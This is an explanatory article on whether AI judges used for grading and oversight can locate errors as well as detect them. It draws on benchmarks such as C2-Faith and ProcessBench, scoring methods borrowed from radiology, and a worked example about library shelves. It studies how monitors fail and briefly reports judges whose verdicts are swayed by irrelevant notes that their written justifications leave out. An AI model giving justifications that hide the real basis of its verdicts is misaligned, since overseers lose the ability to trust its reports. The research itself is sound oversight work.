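# Can AI judges locate errors as well as they detect them?

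## What it means to detect an error and to locate one

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a piece of work, usually one written by another model. Developers use such judges to grade answers, filter training data, review code and monitor software agents, because there is too much text for people to read. Detection means giving the correct verdict that flawed work contains an error, and localization means identifying where the error is. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that judges were much better at detection than at localization. They had a model rewrite one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions so that it no longer followed from the step before. Three language models from 2025, acting as judges, flagged 88 to 94% of the altered solutions but named the altered step in only 56 to 68%.

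The difference matters for scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. If people are told only that there is a mistake, they must still search work that is too long or too hard for them. Being told where it is gives them one thing to check.

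### One wrong step in six

Take an invented exercise. A library buys 15 boxes of 24 books and gives 40 of the books to a school. The rest go on shelves that hold 16 books each. The library already has six empty shelves; new ones cost $9 apiece, plus $20 for delivering the whole order. What does it pay? A model answers:

1. 15 × 24 = 360 books.
2. 360 − 40 = 320 books to shelve.
3. 320 ÷ 16 = 25 shelves.
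4. 25 − 6 = 19 shelves to buy.
5. 19 × $9 = $171.
6. $171 + $20 = $191.

Step 3 is wrong, since 320 ÷ 16 is 20. The arithmetic in the later steps is correct but relies on that wrong result, and the true total is $146. Suppose a judge replies that the solution is flawed, that the error is in step 4, and that the library needs 14 new shelves instead of 19, which makes the total $146.

The verdict and the corrected total are right, but the location is off by one step. The reason is half right. The true number of shelves to buy is 14, but 25 − 6 is 19, so step 4 introduced no new error. A judge could arrive at such a reply by solving the problem afresh, seeing that the totals differ, and then looking for a step that might explain the difference.

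Detecting an error, locating it, explaining it and correcting it are four separate tasks. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same four, but asks for the type of error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, instead of a free explanation. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 plant a single error in each of 1,800 solutions to math word problems and then scored models on each task. On the half of the set that came from grade-school problems, GPT-4 detected 93% of the errors, located 84%, named the right type for 52% and reached the right answer for 88%. GPT-3.5 detected 55% and located 15%. The scores themselves mean little now, because those models are long out of date and GPT-4 was tested on errors it had planted itself. It is still interesting that GPT-4 reached the right answer more often than it located the error. Li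 and colleagues point out that naming a step also requires counting, which correcting a solution does not.

In other kinds of work, these tasks combine differently. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on three separate tasks: saying whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique of it and writing a better answer. One of their examples is the sum 505,579 + 900,050, with the answer given as 1,505,629. The critique identifies the wrong digit and says it should be 4, so it both locates and corrects the error. Another example is a summary of a story set inside the game Minecraft. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention a video game. This explains the problem well but points to no obvious place in the summary, because the error is an omission. Saunders and colleagues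 also asked whether a model that can tell a poor answer from a good one can say what is wrong with the poor one. The difference between these two abilities is called the discriminator-critique gap.

### Units of place and kinds of judge

A judge can locate an error at several levels of precision. The coarsest is the whole answer, which adds nothing to detecting the error. In a worked solution, the natural unit is the step. In prose or a translation, it is the span, a continuous stretch of words that the judge marks as wrong. In a program, it is the line. For an agent, a model that works through a task by running commands or searching the web, it is the action at which the run went wrong.

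In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. The format uses the earliest wrong step because later steps are hard to label as right or wrong. In step 4 of the library solution, for example, the subtraction is valid, but 19 is the wrong number of shelves to buy.

Some flaws have no specific location in a text, or none that a judge can easily mark. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether judges can mark cultural errors in text, reports that the six best judges found 36 to 72% of explicit linguistic errors but only 19 to 31% of errors in its category for missing cultural content. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, found that judging one step or span at a time reveals local failures, such as an agent that has stalled. Judging the whole response worked better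 for detecting shallow reflection or an answer that has drifted off topic. A judge that detects drift without locating it may not have made a mistake.

The most common kind of judge is an ordinary language model prompted to assess the work. It can return whatever the prompt specifies, including a step number and a reason.

A trained critic is a model that has had further training in writing critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked critiques of that code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings. Each of CriticGPT's comments quotes the code it criticizes, so every criticism identifies a span.

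A process reward model, in its basic form, gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1…s_t)). Here x is the problem, s_1…s_t are the steps so far, f is the output of a neural network, and σ maps that output to a value between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole solution. Other versions of process reward models answer in text. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one that returns a single yes or no, one that returns a verdict on every step, and one that writes a rationale before each verdict.

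A process reward model can detect an error without locating it, even though its verdict on a solution comes from its step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores to get the probability that every step is correct. If all six steps of a solution score 0.88, the product is 0.46. With a cut-off of 0.5, the solution counts as flawed, but none of its steps does.

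A newer kind of judge produces no text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list. If the options are "flawed" and "sound", the output includes neither the error's location nor a reason for the verdict. The median language-model judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgment, so people now have a strong financial incentive to go without both.

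### Why the two abilities could come apart

A verdict between two options carries at most one bit of information. Naming one of n places carries up to log₂(n) bits more, which is about 2.6 bits for the six-step library solution and 7.6 for a program of 200 lines. A judge that correctly detected an error in the library solution but had no information about its location could pick a step at random and be right one time in six, so fair comparisons need a correction for guessing. Errors are not spread evenly, so naming the place carries less information than this maximum. In ProcessBench's easier problems, a large share of errors fall in the first four steps, so a judge that always guesses an early step is right more often than one time in n.

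More possible answers also leave more room for disagreement, among people too. Zheng and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level mathematics check each solution, and brought in more when the three disagreed. Among the olympiad-level solutions they kept from their hardest source, the first three experts agreed on 80% of those finally labelled "correct", but on only 48% of those with an error, where they had to name the same step to agree. Some of that disagreement will have been about whether there was an error at all, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one.

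The number of bits a judge must report doesn't measure how hard the answer is to find. A more serious reason for detection and location to differ is that a judge can reach a verdict from an overall impression but can't locate an error that way. It might call an answer wrong because $191 seems like a lot for a few shelves, because its own total is different, or because the tone is off. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical decision model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 99% to 42% when that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. The language-model judges of 2026 shared the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached irrelevant notes to answers, such as the author's age or education. The notes changed the judges' verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned them in their written justifications. Neither experiment was about finding errors, but both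 show that verdicts can change for reasons that don't correspond to any particular place in the work.

*Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reviews experiments by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists saw a mammogram for half a second. The radiologists told abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance, but did no better than chance when they had to click on the abnormality. They also beat chance, though by less, on images of the healthy breast of women who had signs of cancer in the other one. Evans and colleagues concluded that the first glance gives a general sense that something is abnormal but not where it is.

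Carrigan and colleagues doubted that readers can detect an abnormality without locating it. They showed 12 experienced readers mammograms with at most one distinct mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. In the hardest condition, dense tissue shown for the shorter time, 11% of the clicks that followed a correct detection landed on the mass, compared with 4.4% expected by chance. Allowing a margin around the mass raised this to 20%, compared with 9% by chance. Much of the apparent detection without location came from near misses, clicks on another suspicious feature, or lucky guesses. But their images left out the more diffuse distortions that Evans and colleagues had included, so the older finding may still hold for abnormalities without a clear edge.

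### Why they might not

A judge that checks the library solution line by line finds the error at step 3, where 320 divided by 16 should be 20, so it locates the error before it decides that the solution is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Even when the final answer can be checked, comparing answers can miss errors. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, 52% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step. A judge that reliably catches those must be basing its verdict on the steps.

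There is evidence that the two abilities go together. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that a model had drawn from retrieved documents, with known alterations. When the judges flagged an error, the passage they cited was an altered one 94.0 to 98.5% of the time. Citing the right passage is easier than identifying the exact error, and the figure covers only the errors that the judges flagged. Still, judges that flagged errors on a vague impression would be unlikely to cite the right passage so often.

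A model can also locate an error without being able to detect it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note on its own. Flipping a coin for every note would get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than random. Many flagged both notes. In most of those cases, the model had cited the erroneous sentence in the flawed note, so it had found the right place but could not tell whether the sentence there was wrong. The sentence with the diagnosis is a decent guess for where an error would be if the note had one.

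### Precision, recall, F1 and false alarms

That last result is a reason to be careful with scores. Suppose a judge reads 10 flawed solutions and 10 sound ones, and flags 8 of the flawed ones and 4 of the sound ones.

- Recall is the share of flawed items that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 0.80. On whole solutions this is the detection rate.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 12, or 0.67.
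- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags: 4 of 10, or 0.40.
- F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.73.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either number is low, but on balanced data it is weak protection against a judge that flags too much. A judge that flags all 20 solutions has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, as Zhang and Beheshti note, even though it hasn't distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones. Its false-alarm rate is 1, which makes the problem obvious. The judges in *C2-Faith* were not that bad, but when they read whole solutions they flagged 40 to 55% of the sound ones, which makes a detection rate of 90% less impressive.

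The same measures work for spans if one counts words instead of solutions. If the wrong phrase is four words long and the judge marks six words, three of them from that phrase, then recall is 0.75, precision 0.50 and F1 0.60.

Suppose the judge of the 20 solutions also names a step each time it flags one, and names the right step in 5 of the 8 flawed solutions it caught. It has detected 80% of the errors and located 50%, a detection-localization gap of 30 points. ProcessBench also reports an "F1" for such a judge, but calculates it differently, as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the right step counts, and the accuracy on sound ones. This judge's accuracies are 0.50 and 0.60, so its ProcessBench F1 is 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary F1 of its verdicts. The judge that flags everything has a ProcessBench F1 of 0 because it gets every sound solution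 wrong.

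## How to compare the two abilities fairly

Subtracting a judge's localization rate from its detection rate can be a very misleading way to compare the two abilities. If a judge detects 90% of errors in one test and locates 60% in another, the difference is 30 points. A judge that only guesses can have a larger gap. Suppose it flips a coin to decide whether a 13-step solution is flawed and, on heads, names a step at random. It flags 50% of flawed solutions and names the right step in about 4%. Its gap is 46 points, larger than any that Mittal and Arike found, although it can do neither task.

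The two tasks have different chance levels, so a location score should be reported alongside its own. For example, Zhang and Beheshti give a 12.6% chance of citing the erroneous sentence at random in one of their sets of clinical notes. The test also needs items without errors, because a judge that flips a coin would flag half of those too, which would show that it was guessing.

Exact match is also harsher than yes-or-no scoring because it gives no credit for near misses, which are possible only when locating an error. A judge that names step 7 when the error is in step 8 gets the same zero as one that names step 1. Human annotators often disagree about the exact location of an error, so some misses may only reflect which label was chosen.

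Finally, two published scores usually come from different items or different tasks, which can distort the comparison even within one paper. Mittal and Arike tested judges on whole solutions and also on an easier task, in which the judge saw a solution only up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed from the ones before. On whole solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 88.4% and named the altered step in 55.8%, a gap of 33 points. Replacing the 88.4% with its 94.7% detection rate from the easier task widens the gap to 39 points. For GPT-4.1, the same substitution shrinks the gap from 32 points to 25. Someone who mixed the tasks would conclude that DeepSeek-V3.1 is much worse than GPT-4.1 at locating errors, although their gaps on whole solutions differ by only one point.

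A fair comparison takes both abilities from the same reading of the same items. For the flawed items, it reports three rates:

- flagged: the share of flawed items that the judge flags;
- flagged and correctly placed: the share that it flags and for which it names the right place;
- correctly placed, given flagged: among the flawed items it flags, the share for which it names the right place.

It also reports the false-alarm rate on items without errors. The judge described at the end of the previous section correctly located 5 of the 8 errors it flagged, or 63%.

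The gap between detection and location is a poor way to rank judges on its own, because it equals the share of flawed items a judge flags times the share of those flags that are misplaced. A judge that flags few errors can only have a small gap. If it flags 20% of flawed items and locates the error in half of those, its gap is 10 points. A judge that flags 90% and locates the error in four-fifths of those has a gap of 18 points, although it is better at both tasks.

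### Predicting location from detection

Radiologists faced the same problem decades ago. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, point out that in an ordinary detection test, a radiologist can miss a lesion, mistake noise elsewhere in the image for one, and still get credit for detecting it.

A reader of a medical image is assumed to form some degree of confidence that a lesion is present and to answer yes if that confidence exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the reader catches more lesions but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a hit counts only when the reader also gives the right location, the curve drops by an amount that depends on how precisely the reader has to point. Metz and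 colleagues call this lower curve the localization ROC (LROC) curve. The detection-localization gap at a given false-alarm rate is the vertical distance between the two curves at that rate.

In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) developed a model that uses the ROC curve for detection alone to predict how well a reader will both detect and locate a signal. They confirmed it in an experiment where readers had to say which quarter of the image contained the signal. If performance on the simpler task predicts performance on the harder one, a gap between the two doesn't by itself show a special weakness at locating.

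A toy model makes this concrete. A judge reads a solution with M steps and gives each step a suspicion score. It flags the solution if the highest score exceeds a threshold t, and it names the step with that score. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2020), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks*, state the same rule for images in which a lesion can appear in one of several places. Let F0(t) be the probability that a sound step scores below t, F1(t) the same probability for a flawed step, and f1 the probability density of the flawed step's score. If the scores are independent and a flawed solution has exactly one flawed step, then:

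- False-alarm rate = 1 − F0(t)^M. The judge passes a sound solution only if all M steps score below t.
- Share flagged = 1 − F1(t) × F0(t)^(M−1). It passes a flawed solution only if the flawed step and the M − 1 sound ones all score below t.
- Share flagged and correctly placed = the integral, from t upwards, of f1(x) × F0(x)^(M−1) dx. The flawed step must have some score x above t, and every sound step must score below x.

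This example assumes that solutions have 10 steps, that the scores of sound steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the flawed step's score follows the same distribution shifted up by 2. The results for four thresholds are below, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Threshold | False alarms | Flagged | Flagged and correctly placed | Correctly placed, given flagged | Gap (points) |
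|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6% | 35% | 30% | 88% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 21% | 59% | 47% | 80% | 12 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 83% | 61% | 73% | 23 |
| 1.0 | 82% | 97% | 66% | 69% | 30 |

At a threshold of 2, the gap is 12 points, even though the judge uses the same scores for both tasks and has no special difficulty locating errors. The gap comes from the 12% of flawed solutions that the judge flags but in which a sound step happened to get the highest score. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the gap to 30 points without changing how well the judge tells a flawed step from a sound one. The judge flags more solutions, and many of its extra detections are lucky. Two judges' gaps are therefore comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. A real judge's gap is interesting if it is larger than a model like this predicts.

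In the model, the judge bases its verdict on its single most suspicious step, which isn't always the best way to reach a verdict. Zhou and colleagues note that when the only question is whether a lesion is present, an ideal observer can add up the probabilities of all the possible locations. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a six-step solution is sound and a 10% chance that the error is in any given step. It should call the solution flawed, since the chance of that is 60%, but any step it names has only a 10% chance of being the right one. So even a judge that reasons perfectly can detect an error without being able to locate it. If it instead had to pick the single most likely of the seven possibilities, it would call the solution sound.

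Radiologists still use the LROC curve. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, count a hit only if the observer detects the lesion and marks it within an acceptable distance of its true position. The curve suits items with at most one flaw, but an essay or a program can have several, and a judge may mark several places. For images with several lesions or marks, *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) matches each mark to the known lesions and calculates the fraction of lesions located, rather than the fraction of patients. Plotting that fraction against the false-positive rate gives a curve much like the LROC. The same method would work for a judge that attaches a confidence score to every span it marks.

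### The dispute over mammograms

Toy models can't settle whether people ever really detect something without knowing where it is. The best-known attempts to find out are experiments with briefly shown mammograms, and the debate about them is mostly about scoring.

As the previous section described, a half-second glimpse lets radiologists detect abnormalities but not locate them. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) measures how well they detect them. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image was, and detection was measured with d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average ratings of abnormal and normal images in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the rater can't tell them apart, and the flawed step in the toy model has a d′ of 2. The radiologists had a d′ of 1.16 for images of a single breast. For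 the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, d′ was still 0.59.

In another of their experiments, the radiologists saw only small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. Their d′ was 0.33 to 0.40 for distinguishing lesion-free patches in women with cancer from patches in healthy women. Evans and colleagues calculate that eight such patches, if their evidence were independent, would together give a d′ of 0.9 to 1.2, about as high as for whole images or slightly higher. Like the judge with a 10% suspicion of every step, a radiologist could reach a fairly good verdict by combining weak evidence from the whole image, even if that evidence didn't show where the lesion was.

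As the previous section described, Carrigan and colleagues attributed much of this to near misses, other suspicious features and lucky guesses. They also noted that a test that fails to find above-chance pointing doesn't show that there is none.

In their own experiment, which used only distinct masses, participants located the masses better than chance in every condition. In dense breasts, where pointing was worst, the data from the quarter-second images favoured some knowledge of location over none by a factor of about 15. In less dense breasts, where masses are easier to see, 35% of the clicks that followed a correct detection landed on the mass when the image was shown for a quarter of a second, and 55% when it was shown for a full second. For near misses, they allowed a margin of 27 mm, the radius of the largest mass in the set.

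Carrigan and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses using a method from Howe and Webb (2014), *Detecting Unidentified Changes*. The method imagines an observer who always knows where a flaw is when they detect it. Out of A flawed items, this observer truly sees the flaw in S and flags each of the others with probability P, the false-alarm rate. The number flagged is then Y = S + P(A − S), which rearranges to S = (Y − PA)/(1 − P). The remaining Y − S flags are lucky guesses. Multiplying them by Q, the probability that a guessed location is wrong, gives the number of correct detections with a wrong location expected from luck alone. Carrigan and colleagues print the formula as Q(Y − PA)/(1 − P), which looks like a misprint because it multiplies Q by the number seen instead of the number guessed.

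For the judge from the previous section, A is 10, Y is 8 and P is 0.4, so S is 6.7 and 1.3 of its correct flags are guesses. If each solution has six steps, Q is 5/6, and guessing accounts for about 1.1 misplaced flags. The judge misplaced three, which leaves about two unexplained, too few to draw a conclusion from.

On the dense images, which most resembled those of Evans and colleagues, Carrigan and colleagues found that detection without location was no more frequent than guessing would produce. Only the easier images showed any sign of an excess, and there were too few trials to test it.

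The correction doesn't always make the effect disappear. In one of Howe and Webb's experiments, people saw 30 red and green disks, then a blank screen, then the disks again, sometimes with three disks of one colour switched to the other. Out of 100 changes, they noticed 88.7 on average but clicked on a changed disk in 64.2. The difference is 24.5, and guessing would explain 3.2. Howe and Webb suspected that people had noticed a shift in the overall balance of red and green, so they ran a control with rectangles that were half red and half green, where two rectangles could swap their halves without changing the balance. People then detected without locating in 11.2 of 100 changes, not reliably more than the 7.6 that guessing would explain. With photographs of a person who had, for example, put on a hat or taken off her glasses, the figures were 13.0 against 8.7, a small but reliable excess.

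Later mammogram studies also support the idea that radiologists can detect a signal of cancer that has no specific location. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms of women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists could distinguish images with no visible sign of cancer from those of healthy women at better than chance. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) suggests that there are probably two kinds of first impression, one that guides the eye to a lesion and one that comes from the texture of the whole breast.

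The most sensible reading of the dispute seems to be that people's ability to locate an abnormality depends on its type. When it is a distinct object, people who detect it usually have some idea where it is, though strict scoring hides this. When it changes the overall statistics of the image, they can detect it, but there is no specific location to point to. A single wrong step in a mathematical solution is much more like a distinct object, so a judge that notices it probably knows roughly where it is.

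### One altered step in each of 450 solutions

Mittal and Arike give nearly all the numbers needed to check this for AI judges. They started from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human labels on individual steps, and kept 450 solutions to competition problems in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. The solutions had 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13. They chose the step to alter at random from those between 30% and 90% of the way through. A model then rewrote that step to add an error. It might flip a comparison, swap two quantities or apply the wrong rule, changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", for example.

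The judges had to return the number of the first step that did not follow from the ones before it, or −1 if every step followed. They also read the unaltered solutions, which gives a false-alarm rate for the same task.

| | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered solutions flagged | 94.2% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Flagged and correctly placed | 68.0% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| Gap (points) | 26.2 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
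| Correctly placed, given flagged | 72% | 65% | 63% |
| Within one step, given flagged | 75.9% | 72.9% | 76.1% |
| Within two steps, given flagged | 79.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 40.4% | 54.9% | 49.3% |

Near misses explain some of the gap, and more for some judges than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the lowest score on exact match but the highest within two steps. Once it has flagged something, it would be the best of the three for deciding which part of a solution to reread. But 19 to 24% of the flags on altered solutions are still more than two steps from the error.

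All three judges tended to place the error too early. On average, o4-mini placed it 1.20 steps before the altered step, GPT-4.1 0.82 steps before and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.44 steps before. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges flag the first suspicious-looking step without searching further for the real error.

In the second half of the benchmark, Mittal and Arike deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps missing, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and a list of what was missing. This half tests only whether judges notice omissions, since it doesn't ask them where the missing steps belong.

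### How much of the gap false alarms explain

The table shows high false-alarm rates on sound solutions, in which people had approved every step, so many of the judges' flags on altered solutions probably had nothing to do with the alteration. A comparison with the single-step task supports this. GPT-4.1 flagged 82.7% of altered steps when shown the step directly, but 89.3% of altered solutions when it had to find the step itself, which ought to be harder. For o4-mini, the rate also rose, from 92.0% to 94.2%. The most likely reason is that a whole solution has a dozen other steps the judge can wrongly flag, and any false alarm on an altered solution counts as a detection.

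Mittal and Arike account for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which leaves 54 points for o4-mini, 39 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 34 for GPT-4.1. They don't correct the gap itself. The calculations that follow are rough and are not theirs.

The simplest comparison uses the guessing correction from the mammogram study. If H is the share of altered solutions flagged and F is the false-alarm rate, the share in which the judge truly detected the error is (H − F)/(1 − F). For o4-mini this is (0.942 − 0.404)/(1 − 0.404), or 90%. For GPT-4.1 it is 76% and for DeepSeek-V3.1 77%. Subtracting the exact-match scores leaves gaps of 22, 19 and 21 points respectively, which are between a seventh and two-fifths smaller than the original gaps. Correcting for lucky guesses about the error's location would change these gaps by a point at most, since a random guess rarely picks the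 right step out of 13.

However, it treats a false alarm as a guess that matters only when the judge has missed the real error. A judge that works through a solution from the beginning can raise a false alarm at step 3 and never report the real error at step 8, and so give the wrong location even if it would have easily recognized that error. This is a realistic worry here because the prompt asked for the first step that doesn't follow.

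We can estimate the effect of false alarms by assuming that a judge stops at the first step it finds suspicious and that a false alarm is equally likely at every step. The altered step was on average about 56% of the way through the solution. If a judge wrongly flags a share F of sound solutions, it should reach that point without a false alarm with probability (1 − F)^0.56. For o4-mini this is 0.596^0.56, or 0.75. It must then recognize the altered step, which it did 92.0% of the time on the single-step task. Multiplying the two gives an expected exact-match score of 0.69, compared with an actual score of 0.68.

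The estimates fit the other two judges less closely. The table compares the estimates with the actual scores and adds two variants. The first takes the chance of recognizing the altered step from the corrected detection rates above instead of the single-step task. The second assumes that the judge names the most suspicious step, as in the toy model, instead of stopping early. It uses 13 steps per solution and sets the threshold and the size of the shift to match each judge's detection and false-alarm rates.

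| Exact match | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Stops at first suspicious step, recognition rate from single-step task | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Stops at first suspicious step, corrected detection rate | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Names most suspicious step | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

If the judges stopped at the first suspicious step, false alarms could explain most or all of the gap. The estimates based on this assumption differ from the actual scores by up to 9 points, with some too high and others too low. If the judges instead considered the whole solution and named the worst step, false alarms would produce gaps of only 8, 21 and 18 points, compared with actual gaps of 26, 32 and 33. Between a third and about 70% of each actual gap would then need another explanation, such as real difficulty with pointing to the error or counting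 steps. The wording of the prompt and the judges' tendency to point too early both make it more likely that they stopped at the first suspicious step.

Some details don't fit the explanation that false alarms make judges point too early. More false alarms should mean a stronger tendency to do so, but o4-mini raised the fewest and had the strongest tendency. If false alarms fell evenly on the seven or so steps before the altered one, only about 3 to 6% of flags would land on the step just before it. Counting answers one step off in either direction as correct adds 4 points to o4-mini's score, which roughly matches, but 13 points to DeepSeek-V3.1's. DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have often noticed the real error but named the step next to it.

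The assumption that false alarms are equally likely at every step may also be wrong. Mittal and Arike list the solution as the judge's input, but not the problem. If the judges really didn't see the problem, a step that brings in a fact from it could look unsupported, and such steps are probably most common near the beginning. Early false alarms would then be more frequent than the estimate assumes, and some would be reasonable answers to a badly posed question. The recognition rates come from a different task, with its own false alarms, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini recognized altered steps more easily late in a solution than early on. Mittal and Arike used one prompt per task and warn that a better one might remove some of the failures. All three judges date from 2025, and current models may raise far fewer false alarms.

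A more direct test could use the existing data. Each judge read both versions of every solution, and when it raised a false alarm on the sound version, it also named a step. If it named the same early step in both versions, the alteration had nothing to do with its answer. Counting those cases would show how often a false alarm had hidden the real error, without assuming where false alarms fall.

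## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Mittal and Arike deliberately inserted the errors in their test, but most other tests of this kind use mistakes that models made on their own while solving problems. In these tests, as in C2-Faith, the judge names the first wrong step or answers that there is none.

In these tests, judges look for the first error because later steps that build on it are hard to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict rule that counts a step as wrong if it builds on an error, even if its own logic is valid. Under that rule, steps 3 to 6 of the library solution are all wrong. Step 3 is the first wrong step with or without the rule, so when judges only have to find the first error, nobody has to decide how to label steps 4 to 6.

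Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that the first error in a long proof may be trivial, such as a mistake in notation, while a later flaw ruins the argument. If the label marks only the first error, a judge that picks the serious flaw is scored as wrong. Their experts read each proof to the end and marked the first fatal error separately from errors that a small repair would fix.

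### Finding errors and correcting them

The best-known early study is *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four kinds, people without special expertise labelled the first mistake in each solution and agreed almost perfectly with one another. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

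GPT-4 was the best of five judges. It gave the right answer, either the correct step or "no mistake", for 53% of solutions when asked about each step separately, and for 40% when asked about the whole solution at once. But each extra question was another chance to raise a false alarm. Across the models, accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell as the number of questions and the length of the answers grew.

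Tyen and colleagues also checked whether flagging a mistake predicted a wrong final answer. With step-by-step questions, GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86 on this, depending on the puzzle, compared with 43 to 68% for locating the mistake. The gap is misleading because the first score is an average of F1 scores weighted towards the wrong answers, which made up 85% of the solutions. A judge that called every answer wrong would have scored 78, and GPT-4 did barely better than that. These results therefore don't show that GPT-4 could detect errors but not locate them.

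Tyen and colleagues tested correction by telling PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce something different, and then continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5 to 22%. Rewriting also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right. In simulations where the given location was sometimes wrong, rewriting fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones for most puzzles once the location was right about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that at locating mistakes.

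### ProcessBench and its ceiling

ProcessBench, from December 2024, moved the task to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Because models break up their text inconsistently, another model first divided the solutions into steps of more even size. The experts who labelled the solutions could consult reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution for which no three out of five experts agreed on a label, which removed about 30% of the total. The remaining solutions are probably clearer than the work that judges see in practice.

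GPT-4o averaged 62 on the benchmark's F1, which gives credit for a flawed solution only if the judge names the right step. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), averaged 88. On the hardest source, GPT-4o located 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 34% of the sound solutions, while o1-mini located 75% and wrongly flagged 8%.

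Zheng and colleagues don't report how many flawed solutions each judge flagged without finding the first wrong step, so the gap between detection and localization can't be calculated exactly. But it can't be larger than the share of errors the judge failed to locate. For o1-mini, the gap is therefore at most 11 points on grade-school problems and 25 on the hardest ones.

Process reward models have done less well. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from early 2025, scores 78, according to Pandit and colleagues. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family strongest overall in its comparison, and attributes this to the family's large set of step labels.

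Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer judge, did no better than o1-mini on the easier problems, even with reference solutions. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, needed a judge to find errors that smaller models had missed in their own work, so he tested Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions from the two easier sources. It identified the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of 91. Without reference solutions, o1-mini had scored 93 and 89 on the same two sources.

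Two years of progress should have made some difference, so the labels are probably what limits the scores. Nine of Claude's 15 misses were off by only one step, and the first three human experts had disagreed about a third or more of the flawed solutions in these sources. The easier half of ProcessBench is no longer much use for comparing strong judges.

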